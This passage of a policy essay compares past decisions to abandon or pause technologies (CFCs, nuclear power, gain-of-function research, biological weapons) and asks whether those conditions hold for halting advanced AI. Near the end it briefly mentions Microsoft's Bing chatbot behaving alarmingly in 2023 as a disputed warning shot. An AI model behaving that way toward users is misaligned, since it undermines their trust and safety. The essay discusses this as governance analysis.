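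CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Some manufacturers looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped in about 1981, according to Dugoua's *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021). They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and there was little sign that governments would force anyone to buy them.

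In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if it had "the necessary incentives". It needed that time to finish toxicity tests, build factories and adapt the equipment that used CFCs. It also supported a worldwide limit on emissions, a sharp change for a company that, according to Smith (1998), had led the industry's opposition to further controls since 1975.

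DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain that the two main CFCs earned DuPont little and that their inflation-adjusted price had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and small competitors would struggle to make them. But customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by limiting CFCs everywhere.

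Some writers conclude that the substitutes were ready before the treaty. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Dugoua disagrees. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 possible substitutes, and compared them with counts for chemicals that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, patents and articles on the substitutes were few and not increasing. Afterwards, by her main estimate, patents rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. Another method gives increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

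Dugoua also tested whether companies had been hiding finished products. If they had, they should have filed a burst of patents straight after the treaty, before competitors could. Instead, patents increased gradually. This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but weaker evidence that the treaty caused the research. The increase became statistically significant only in 1989, and by then companies had reasons besides the treaty to look for substitutes. Scientists had confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone, and DuPont had announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

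Much of the dispute is about what "available" means. Chemists had known some of the substitute molecules since the 1930s, but in 1987 nobody could have filled the world's refrigerators with them. Even in March 1988, DuPont warned that people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes if alternatives were late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

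Governments and producers committed themselves to cutting CFCs when the main substitutes were known but not yet sold in quantity. They had known about many of the same substitutes in 1981 and done nothing with them. By 1987 the politics had changed much more than the chemistry. The ozone hole had frightened the public, 79 European and American environmental groups had called for a complete phase-out within ten years, and DuPont expected strict American rules if there was no treaty.

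The likely cost was also bearable. In 1987 an expert team assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Even if a substitute sold for ten times the price of CFCs, filling a car air conditioner that holds one kilogram would cost at most about $16 more.

Andersen and colleagues estimate that other fluorinated chemicals replaced CFCs and related chemicals in only 15 per cent of uses. For the remaining 85 per cent, people adopted different methods, contained the chemicals better or did without the product. Electronics companies, for example, began to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's new compounds. The estimate does not show how much people went without, and it comes from people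 who helped to run the phase-out. Still, someone who looked in 1986 only for a chemical that would work in existing machines would have underestimated how easily the world could give up CFCs.

### What has to go besides the device

Switching away from CFCs also required changes to rules. Some American military specifications required ozone-depleting chemicals, so a contractor could not switch until the armed forces dropped the requirement. Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, argue that ending a socio-technical system (a technology together with the organisations, rules and habits around it) also means ending the policies and institutions that support it. That usually requires new policies and institutions solely to manage the ending.

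Stegmaier and colleagues' main example is the European Union's ban on incandescent light bulbs, which was about wasted energy rather than danger. Before the ban, manufacturers, officials and campaigners had to agree that the waste was a problem and keep agreeing for years. The ban began with 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and extended in stages to weaker ones by September 2012. LED lamps were not ready for the market until 2011. Shops already sold other energy-saving lamps, so people could still light their homes, and the staged ban gave manufacturers time to improve the replacements. As with CFCs, the decision came before the best substitute was available. They caution that the case is exceptional, because there was little resistance and the lighting industry had itself considered proposing a phase-out.

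They also stress what they call aftercare. A country that closes its reactors still has to store nuclear waste, and health officials may still use DDT against insects that spread disease, although farmers may not. Substitutes can need regulation too. The energy-saving lamps that replaced many incandescent bulbs contain mercury, so governments agreed to limit those lamps as well. Members of the Montreal Protocol added controls on one group of CFC substitutes in 1992, because they still damaged ozone, and on another in 2016, because they were powerful greenhouse gases. A government that counts only the cost of replacing a technology will underestimate the work that remains.

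Giving up a technology takes the least work when it has not yet spread. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* distinguishes promising developments that fail during implementation from established systems that decline. The British airship scheme was the first kind. The government had hangars, one remaining ship and a staff to dispose of, but no airlines or passengers depended on airships.

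Other technologies end without anyone deciding that they should. *Killing the coal* contrasts this fading out with phasing out, which takes an active effort. The innovation researchers Bruno Turnheim and Frank Geels described in 2012 how established systems lose stability as part of a wider transition, whereas Stegmaier and colleagues focus on deliberate exits.

Koretsky and Stegmaier complain in *Technologies in Decline* that scholars have paid far more attention to how technologies arise than to how they end. The collection, which they edited with Turnheim and Harro van Lente, covers coal, leaded petrol and the internal combustion engine, among others. But studies of technologies in decline have the same selection problem as lists of abandonments. They are good evidence about what giving up a technology involves, but much weaker evidence about why some societies attempt it and others do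 not.

### Ten cases compared

The table includes technologies that people kept as well as ones they gave up. Deaths are from the accident that prompted the decision or debate, even if it happened in another country.

| Case | Deaths | Substitute at the time | Owners | Organised opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British airships, 1930 | 48 | Liners, much slower | Government | No | Given up |
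| Hydrogen passenger airships, 1937 | 36 | Liners; aeroplanes soon | One German airline | No | Given up |
| CFCs, 1985 | None counted | In view, not ready | A few large producers | Strong | Given up |
| German reactors, 2011 | About 1,400 at Fukushima, mostly from the evacuation | Coal, imports, renewables | A few utilities | Strong | Given up |
| Dutch voting machines, 2006 | None | Paper ballots | Hundreds of municipalities | Strong | Given up |
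| Methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, 1984 | Thousands at Bhopal | Other ways to run the plant | One company | Local | Given up after 26 years |
| Jet airliners, 1954 | 56 | Propeller aircraft, slower | Several makers and airlines | No | Repaired and kept |
| Chinese dams, 1975 | 26,000–240,000 | None for flood control | The state | No | Kept |
| French reactors, 1986 | 4,000 or more from Chernobyl | Very costly | One state company | Isolated | Kept |
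| Chlorine gas at American water plants, 2001 | None from an attack on a plant | Bleach | Thousands of plants | Scattered | Kept at most plants |

The number of deaths doesn't predict well whether a society will simplify or give up a technology. China kept its dams after by far the deadliest accident in the table, while the Dutch gave up voting machines even though they had caused no deaths.

The availability of a substitute is a better predictor of which technologies people gave up. All six that they gave up had some kind of substitute, and the two technologies without a tolerable one, Chinese dams and French reactors, stayed in use. But airlines kept jets and most water plants kept chlorine gas, although both could have used something else. A substitute seems to make giving up a technology possible without making it likely.

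The number of people who had to agree also mattered, as it did in the returns to older methods. Thousands of American water plants each chose their own disinfectant, and no single country could have ended jet travel. In all six cases of giving up a technology, people could at least foresee a substitute, and a fairly small group could make the decision. Each of the four technologies that people kept lacked one of these conditions.

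The plant at Institute does not fit this pattern. Its owners had a substitute and needed nobody else's agreement, but they kept storing methyl isocyanate for decades after Bhopal. People who can give up a technology still need a reason to do it. For CFCs, the reason was a mixture of public fear, expected regulation and profit. For British airships, it was mostly money.

Ten cases also prove very little. If substitutes had no effect, the two cases without one would still both fall among the four kept technologies 13 per cent of the time, because 6 of the 45 possible pairs of cases lie entirely in that group. If the Institute plant counts as kept, which it was for 26 years, the figure rises to 22 per cent. Even these calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the cases as a random and independent sample. Two of the cases are about airships and two are about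 reactors, and anyone who fills in the table already knows how each case ended.

That knowledge can affect the coding. A liner took weeks to reach India, and an airship might have taken days. If a liner does not count as a substitute, Britain gave up airships without having one, and the pattern fails. The table also has four possible explanations, which make 15 combinations, counting each one alone. With only ten cases, one of the 15 could easily fit by luck.

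None of the ten cases involves a society giving up something it depended on and could not replace. The British airships come closest to lacking a substitute, but nobody depended on them.

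## Whether the decision lasts when needs change or rivals do not follow

A substitute that is cheap when a country adopts it can be expensive ten years later. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas became much more expensive in Europe, and several governments that had decided to leave nuclear power began to reconsider. Sceptics would say that most decisions to give up a technology are eventually reversed like this. Nuclear power is the best test of that claim, because many countries decided to leave it long enough ago to see whether those decisions lasted.

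### Belgium, Switzerland and Italy change their laws

Belgium's lower house voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal the country's nuclear phase-out law on 15 May 2025, 22 years after parliament had passed it. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, the government wanted more energy independence, competitive prices and faster decarbonisation. The law had already been losing force. The first reactor, Doel 1, was due to close in 2015, but amendments gave it ten more years. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government also began negotiating to keep the last two reactors running.

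Yet a law can achieve much of its purpose before it is repealed. Belgium's repeal came too late for five of its seven reactors, which closed between September 2022 and the end of 2025, two of them after the vote. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, reports that the remaining two will run until 2035 and that the government would like to revive some of the closed ones.

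Swiss voters approved a gradual nuclear phase-out in 2017. They banned new reactors but let the existing ones run for as long as the regulator considers them safe, so Switzerland still has four. In June 2026, parliament backed a government proposal to lift the ban, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). The government made the proposal in response to "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative that demands electricity for everyone at all times.

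Opponents of new nuclear plants in Switzerland needed 50,000 signatures to force a popular vote and collected more than 125,000, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants*. They argue that nuclear power is dangerous and would make the country more dependent on imported uranium, particularly from Russia. They estimate that one new plant would cost at least 25 billion francs, and Le News' *Referendum campaign launched against Swiss return to nuclear power* (2026) reports their complaint that the government has not explained who would pay. The vote is on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*). Until then, the Swiss decision against new nuclear plants is in doubt but has not been reversed.

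Italy has gone back and forth more than either. It voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, planned new reactors after 2008, and rejected them in a second referendum in 2011, after Fukushima. In September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 to pass Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's bill to bring back nuclear power. The energy minister cited volatile energy markets, geopolitical tension, climate targets and the cost to families and businesses. He also argued from competition, telling senators that Italy could not stand by while other countries developed the technology.

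The law authorises the government to write the rules for nuclear power but does not approve a reactor. The government's tasks include drawing up a national programme and creating an independent safety authority (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026). A group of French and Italian companies hopes to have a small reactor running in Italy by 2035. Until one is running, another accident abroad could stop this return to nuclear power, as Fukushima stopped the last one.

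### Japan and Taiwan go back to closed plants

Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but never decided to leave nuclear power for good. From 2014, the government aimed in its energy plans to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. In February 2025 it dropped that aim and called for maximum use of existing plants, partly because new data centres for AI would need electricity. According to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), an overview by the website Nippon.com, 15 reactors had restarted by September 2026.

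Japan's most recent reactor restart was unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran the Fukushima plant. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that the unit had been idle for 13 years and 10 months. TEPCO's customers were paying at least 10 per cent more for electricity than customers of two companies in western Japan that had restarted more reactors. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that, before the prefecture agreed to the restart, TEPCO promised ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs, and the national government offered to pay for all the evacuation routes.

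Returning to nuclear power was expensive. TEPCO has spent about $7.4 billion on safety at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant since 2011, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*. With one 1.36-gigawatt reactor running, that is about $5.4 billion per gigawatt, though the figure would halve if a second reactor of similar size restarts as planned in 2029. Half the people working at unit 6 had never worked at an operating plant, and alarms interrupted the restart twice before commercial operation began in April 2026.

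Japan's return to nuclear power is also far from complete. Of the 54 reactors it had before the accident, 21 are permanently closed, and more than half of the remaining 33 are still idle. In January 2026 it emerged that the owner of the Hamaoka plant had falsified earthquake data, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. The national government wants to build replacements for old reactors. Nippon.com reports two to five by the 2040s, while Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that campaigns against phase-outs, writes of up to 14 by 2040.

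Taiwan changed course soonest after closing its last nuclear plant. The Democratic Progressive Party took power in 2016 with a plan for a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, and the last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down on 17 May 2025. Legislators changed the law that month to let a plant run again after decommissioning had begun. In March 2026 President Lai Ching-te, from the same party, announced that the process of restarting two plants had begun.

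The risk of war is a major reason Taiwan may restart a nuclear plant. Gas and coal supplied 83 per cent of its electricity in 2025, and almost all of both fuels arrives by sea. A legislator cited an American war game in which Taiwan, under a Chinese blockade, ran out of gas in ten days and coal in seven weeks. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026) also mentions air pollution and AI's demand for power.

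Voters backed a restart before the government did. In an August 2025 referendum, 74.2 per cent voted to restart Maanshan, but the measure failed because the 4.3 million yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate (Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart*, 2026). The regulator approved an initial restart plan in September 2026, but this is not a licence to operate (Berliner Zeitung's *Kehrtwende bei der Atomkraft*). The economics minister has named 2028 as the earliest restart date, but he also warned that inspections could take up to six years (Focus Taiwan's *Mothballed Taiwan nuclear power plant's safety check could take years*, 2025). The power company ruled out restarting Taiwan's oldest plant because its equipment had aged too badly.

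### How long the nuclear decisions lasted

For most countries, the period in the table runs from the first national decision to leave or halt nuclear power to the clearest decision to return. Germany's starts in 2011, with its second phase-out, because Merkel's government had loosened the first in 2010.

| Country | Decision to leave or halt | Decision to return | Years | Reactors in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
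| Switzerland | 2017, ban on new plants | 2026, subject to a popular vote | 9 | Four running |
| Taiwan | 2016, phase-out by 2025 | 2026, restart process begun | 10 | None running |
| Japan | 2011, all reactors halted | 2025, maximum use | 14 | 15 restarted |
| Belgium | 2003, phase-out law | 2025, law repealed | 22 | Two running |
| Italy | 1987, referendum | 2026, enabling law | 39 | None |
| Sweden | 1980, referendum | 2023, plan for new reactors | 43 | Six running |
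| Germany | 2011, faster phase-out | None | 15 so far | None |

Kelly's survey of prohibitions left out every ban still in force, and the table would have the same flaw without its last row. Austria and Denmark belong in that row along with Germany. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected it in 1978 and it has never run. Denmark's parliament decided in 1985 not to build nuclear plants, and in 2025 two-thirds of its members voted only to study the question again. Neither country had ever depended on nuclear power, so they gave up less than Germany did by sticking to their decisions.

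Spain may be next to reverse. Its 2019 plan would close seven reactors, which supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, by 2035. In November 2026 conservative parties that favour nuclear power won a general election, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), although the election was mostly about other issues. Two years earlier, the Spanish representative of a clean energy association had told the article's author that Spain was following Germany because Germany was Europe's leading economy. A country that gives up a technology can persuade others to follow, but they will also watch how it fares.

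Governments that went back did so for similar reasons. They wanted secure supplies, lower bills, less carbon and enough electricity for new industries. Their needs had changed, but that doesn't tell us much about whether the original fear of accidents was mistaken. As an accident recedes into the past, people notice a shortage in their next electricity bill.

Poorer countries can feel that pressure sooner. Armenia closed its only nuclear plant, at Metsamor, after an earthquake in December 1988. It restarted one of the two reactors in 1995 because it was desperately short of electricity, even though the danger from earthquakes remained. GRS reports that the reactor now supplies between a quarter and a third of Armenia's power and will close only when a replacement is available.

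### Why the German decision has held

Germany's first nuclear phase-out did not survive a change of government, but the second has lasted through an energy crisis and the present chancellor's own doubts. In March 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called the reduction of nuclear power in Europe a strategic mistake. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he agreed but that Germany's exit was "irreversible", according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es* (2026).

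Part of the obstacle to Germany's return to nuclear power is political. Merz's conservatives govern with the Social Democrats, who oppose nuclear power, and the coalition agreement accepts the exit. ERR's *Merz*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, explains that the conservatives would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany to reverse it, and Merz has ruled out working with that party. The energy companies are not pressing him for a reversal either. The head of RWE, the largest, has said that a private company cannot invest in small reactors because no supplier will guarantee a construction date at a fixed price.

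The other obstacle is physical. At Isar 2, one of the last three reactors to close, workers are already cutting up the parts inside the pressure vessel. The operator received its final dismantling permit, which covers the vessel itself, in autumn 2026 and expects to finish the site in 2040 (Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*). Money is unlikely to delay the work soon, because operators can meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years, according to a government report (Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt*, 2026).

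In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the German government that a restart was still technically feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). The Palisades plant in Michigan set a precedent when it returned from decommissioning to operating status in August 2025. The managers know the German plants well, but they spent their careers in the industry, and their case weakens as workers dismantle the reactors. Merz seems to call the exit "irreversible" because he doesn't have the votes for a restart now and the reactors will eventually be gone.

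Germany has kept other parts of its nuclear industry throughout, and still enriches uranium at Gronau and makes fuel at Lingen. In November 2026, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reported that the federal government planned to take a stake in the enrichment company Urenco, apparently also for military purposes. The stake would not bring back any power stations, but it shows how narrow the German decision was.

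### Pauses in biology

A moratorium is supposed to end, so its ending does not make it a failure. It matters more whether anyone had dealt with the danger by then.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, with DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after another scientist questioned its safety.

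The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as experiments went ahead without the feared harm.

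The Asilomar pause ended because the scientists had a safeguard that most of them trusted. The moratorium succeeded, but it was rather easy to keep. The people who called it were the ones who wanted to do the experiments, and they could end it when they were satisfied. A seven-month delay did them little harm, and hardly any companies depended on the technique yet. The pause would have tested the scientists' restraint much more if they had found no way to contain the bacteria.

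Scientists and governments have several times paused research that makes viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop for 60 days after two teams had made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets, but they waited about a year while governments reviewed the rules. In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadlier strain, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

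None of those accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that good laboratories make mistakes, so a worse accident was possible. The pause was also narrow. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH, said that it had halted 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing each risky proposal before funding it. As at Asilomar, a safeguard replaced the halt, but there was much less agreement among scientists that it was good enough.

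The dispute returned after the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin is still contested. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. It also suspended such research at home until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Lifting a moratorium can therefore be temporary too. American funding rules do not bind laboratories funded elsewhere. None of these pauses lasted long enough to show what American scientists would do if foreign rivals pulled far ahead.

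### The United States gives up biological weapons alone

Rivals should matter most when the technology is a weapon. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research, without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the army tested VX, a chemical nerve agent. The accident and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew attention to the chemical and biological weapons programmes, and Nixon ordered a review of both in May 1969. Officials concluded that biological weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

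The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992. The United States suspected Soviet cheating and later had proof of it, but did not go back to making biological weapons.

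This is the best example of a country keeping to its decision while its main rival did the opposite, but it is weak evidence against the argument from competition. The Americans believed they were giving up very little, and they could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. By the time they knew how large the Soviet programme had been, the Soviet Union no longer existed, so they never had to decide whether to keep to their decision while facing an equally strong rival with a confirmed programme.

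Chemical weapons are a useful comparison with biological weapons because the country and the rival were the same. The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but it kept its stockpile. Military planners thought they might be useful on a European battlefield, and the Reagan administration argued that the country needed modern ones to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. American factories began making a new type of nerve-gas shell in 1987, 18 years after production had stopped. The United States therefore returned to the kind of weapon that had killed the sheep, but not to biological weapons. Military value explains that difference much better than the accident does.

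### Did Japan give up the gun?

Many lists of abandoned technologies, including Kelly's and Maas's, cite the guns of Tokugawa Japan. Most of these accounts go back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Perrin described how Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, how Japanese smiths copied them, and how armies were soon using them by the thousand. He argued that after the Tokugawa shoguns united the country, Japan gave up guns and returned to the sword. He attributed this partly to the attitudes of the samurai, the symbolic value of swords and the difficulty of invading Japan. He hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

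Historians of Japan have not accepted this account. Conrad Totman criticised the book soon after it appeared, and David Howell's later article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a country full of guns. Farmers used them to scare off or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities registered and licensed these guns and treated them largely as farm tools. Samurai domains also kept arsenals. There was no general ban, which probably explains why Kelly and Maas give such different lengths for it.

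Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted who could make and own guns, and for more than two centuries Japanese armies hardly improved them, apparently mainly because they had almost nobody to fight. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home, and no foreign power was threatening to invade. That security ended when American warships arrived in 1853. The shogunate and the domains hurried to buy and copy Western weapons, and by 1868 they were fighting a civil war with modern rifles. The case is evidence that a weapon can stop developing when competition stops, but not that a country will give up an effective weapon while its rivals keep theirs.

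### What undoes a decision and what makes it hold

Shortages have reversed more of these decisions than rivals have, but rivals have reversed them faster. Italy and Sweden returned to nuclear power only after decades of changing energy markets, whereas Japan began to rearm within months of the warships' arrival. Rivals prompt a reversal only if matching them would help. Soviet biological weapons gave the United States no reason to make its own, but the Reagan administration believed that Soviet nerve gas did.

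A change of government often turns such pressure into a reversal, as it did in Belgium and may do in Spain. A party can also try to reverse its own decision, as the one that closed Taiwan's reactors is now doing. Societies give up a technology more easily when a few people can make the decision, as found earlier, but the decision may not last if those people can also undo it. Germany's decision is more durable. A government made it in a few months, but nobody can now assemble the majority needed to undo it. Treaties offer limited protection, since any member can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice if it considers its supreme interests at risk.

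Destroying equipment and losing skills may protect a decision better than law does. Belgium could repeal its phase-out quickly, but repeal would not reopen the five closed reactors. Ireland's shredding of its voting machines is a smaller example. This protection is strongest for technologies that need large plants and experienced staff, and much weaker where the knowledge survives and the equipment is cheap, as in much of biology.

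These explanations make long-lasting decisions weaker evidence of restraint. Austria and Denmark had never relied on reactors, the United States saw little use for biological weapons, and Germany's chancellor regrets a decision he cannot reverse. In none of these cases did a society keep refusing something it badly wanted and could easily have had back. The reversals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Of the six countries in the table that have moved to return to nuclear power, only Japan has so far generated electricity from a reactor it had shut down under the earlier policy, and none has opened a new reactor since deciding to return.

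## Whether the conditions behind past cases hold for advanced AI

In the ten cases compared earlier, the societies that gave up a technology could at least foresee a substitute, and a fairly small group could make the decision. It also helped if people had seen some harm, if opponents were already organised, if the society had little to lose by stopping, and if rivals gained little by carrying on. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

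Maas drew a fairly discouraging conclusion about AI from his survey of restraint. His Verfassungsblog essay lists features that seem to have helped states hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution that owned the work, and public aversion. He thinks these are absent or weaker for AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. The lack of early profit seems especially important, because a nuclear weapons programme earns nothing during development and a finance minister may therefore favour ending it, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next. Maas still wants lawyers to keep restraint available as a backup, because states have held back more often than their interests would predict.

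### Few developers, many copies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading edge of AI as a contest among a handful of laboratories. At several stages in the production of their chips, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A government that wanted to stop further development would have far fewer organizations to deal with than the thousands of American water plants that used chlorine gas.

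Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several compare advanced chips with the uranium and plutonium in bombs, because both are physical things that few people can make. Baker, one of the researchers she covers, argues that inspectors might be able to check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they have with nuclear ones, if governments develop the methods in advance and inspectors concentrate on chips.

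The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. And unlike a reactor, a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

A copied AI model takes far less computation to run than the original took to train. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) puts the computation that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 10²⁵ operations. It also reports an estimate that about 128 specialised chips, each performing about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could run GPT-4 at a satisfactory speed. Even at full capacity, those chips would need about eight years to train it. Controls on chips can therefore delay new models much more than they can contain released or stolen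 ones. The controls will also weaken as programmers find ways to get the same ability from less computation.

### What people would lose

The main doubt about the resisted temptations that AI Impacts studied is that nobody could have captured most of the technologies' value. That doubt does not apply to AI, which makes restraint less likely. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

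Aguirre argues that companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it could replace workers one for one, and labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. If labour costs are half of that total and AI companies collected 2 per cent of them, the companies would take in $1 trillion a year.

But most of this money is only hoped for, and people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they use. Aguirre would leave existing systems running and cap the computation that goes into new ones. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without anything bigger. Even if Webb was too optimistic, a halt to new models would take less from today's users than closing a power station does. This advantage shrinks the longer governments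 wait, because companies reorganise their work around each new model and so have more to lose.

Politicians also can't be sure that AI will bring the growth companies promise. The nuclear industry once promised growth too. But a reactor takes many years to build, while a company can train and sell a model in about a year, so voters may see some of AI's benefits before the next election.

### Would a halt need a police state?

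After 1978, American utilities started almost no new reactors for decades. Ordinary regulation, rather than a war or an economic disaster, helped to make reactors uneconomic, and the rest of the economy kept growing. This is a counterexample for opponents of a long AI pause who say that only a worldwide police state could enforce one, or that a world without more advanced AI would stagnate or collapse. Other countries did not race ahead in nuclear technology either, and new plants mostly use types of reactor that engineers developed before 1970. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places, so strict rules in a leading country can slow a whole field, but it is much harder to stop others from copying something that already exists.

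Critics of this argument say that lists of successful halts leave out the failures, especially bans on things that people could make cheaply and in secret. They add that if AI makes surveillance cheap, governments will be able to enforce far stricter bans than in the past, and some will want to. Most of the precedents also lasted about 50 years or less. Many people alive today would die during a 50-year halt, and they might have benefited from medicines that advanced AI helped to discover.

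The nuclear example is also weak because American utilities could burn coal and gas instead, which kept the economic cost of the halt low. It is much less clear what else could do the work people expect of advanced AI.

### Visible harm

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that even a bad accident would lead governments to restrain AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) points to gain-of-function research, which governments could not agree to ban even though it had hardly any money behind it and Covid-19 had just shown what a dangerous virus could do. He therefore saw little hope that they would restrain AI, which has an enormous industry behind it. By his account, people who tried to improve pandemic policy had achieved "approximately nothing".

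The pandemic is weaker evidence for Soares's pessimism now than when he wrote. The American restrictions of 2025 came five years after the pandemic began and fall far short of a global ban, but they are some response. Covid is also an awkward test, because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory. In the discussion below the essay, a critic pointed out that governments acted strongly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they acted before any disaster on the millennium computer bug and the security of former Soviet weapons. He thought governments were more likely to act when a harm was sudden, when it might affect the decision-makers personally and when a response was ready. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is a harder problem than any of these. That may be true, but then the pessimism depends on how hard the AI problem is, and the pandemic adds little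 support for it.

Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent. Public opinion shifted at once, although the accident did almost no measurable harm. People did not need to understand reactors to be frightened, and in one poll 36 per cent thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. Many Americans already distrusted the nuclear industry, as many now distrust technology companies. But the subsequent reforms to the nuclear regulator seem to have done little for safety, and the industry's own efforts did more. Public alarm after an AI accident could be wasted in the same way if nobody had prepared a workable policy.

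An AI accident may also be harder to interpret. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in 2023, the writer Gwern argued that "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, so people can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or a minor bug that programmers can easily fix (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*).

Barkett and colleagues explain why companies may prefer to see a bug. They borrow the idea of "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Eventually, people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same way, because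 each release without a disaster makes the next easier to approve. They concede that their observations also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They worry more that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for investigators to explain.

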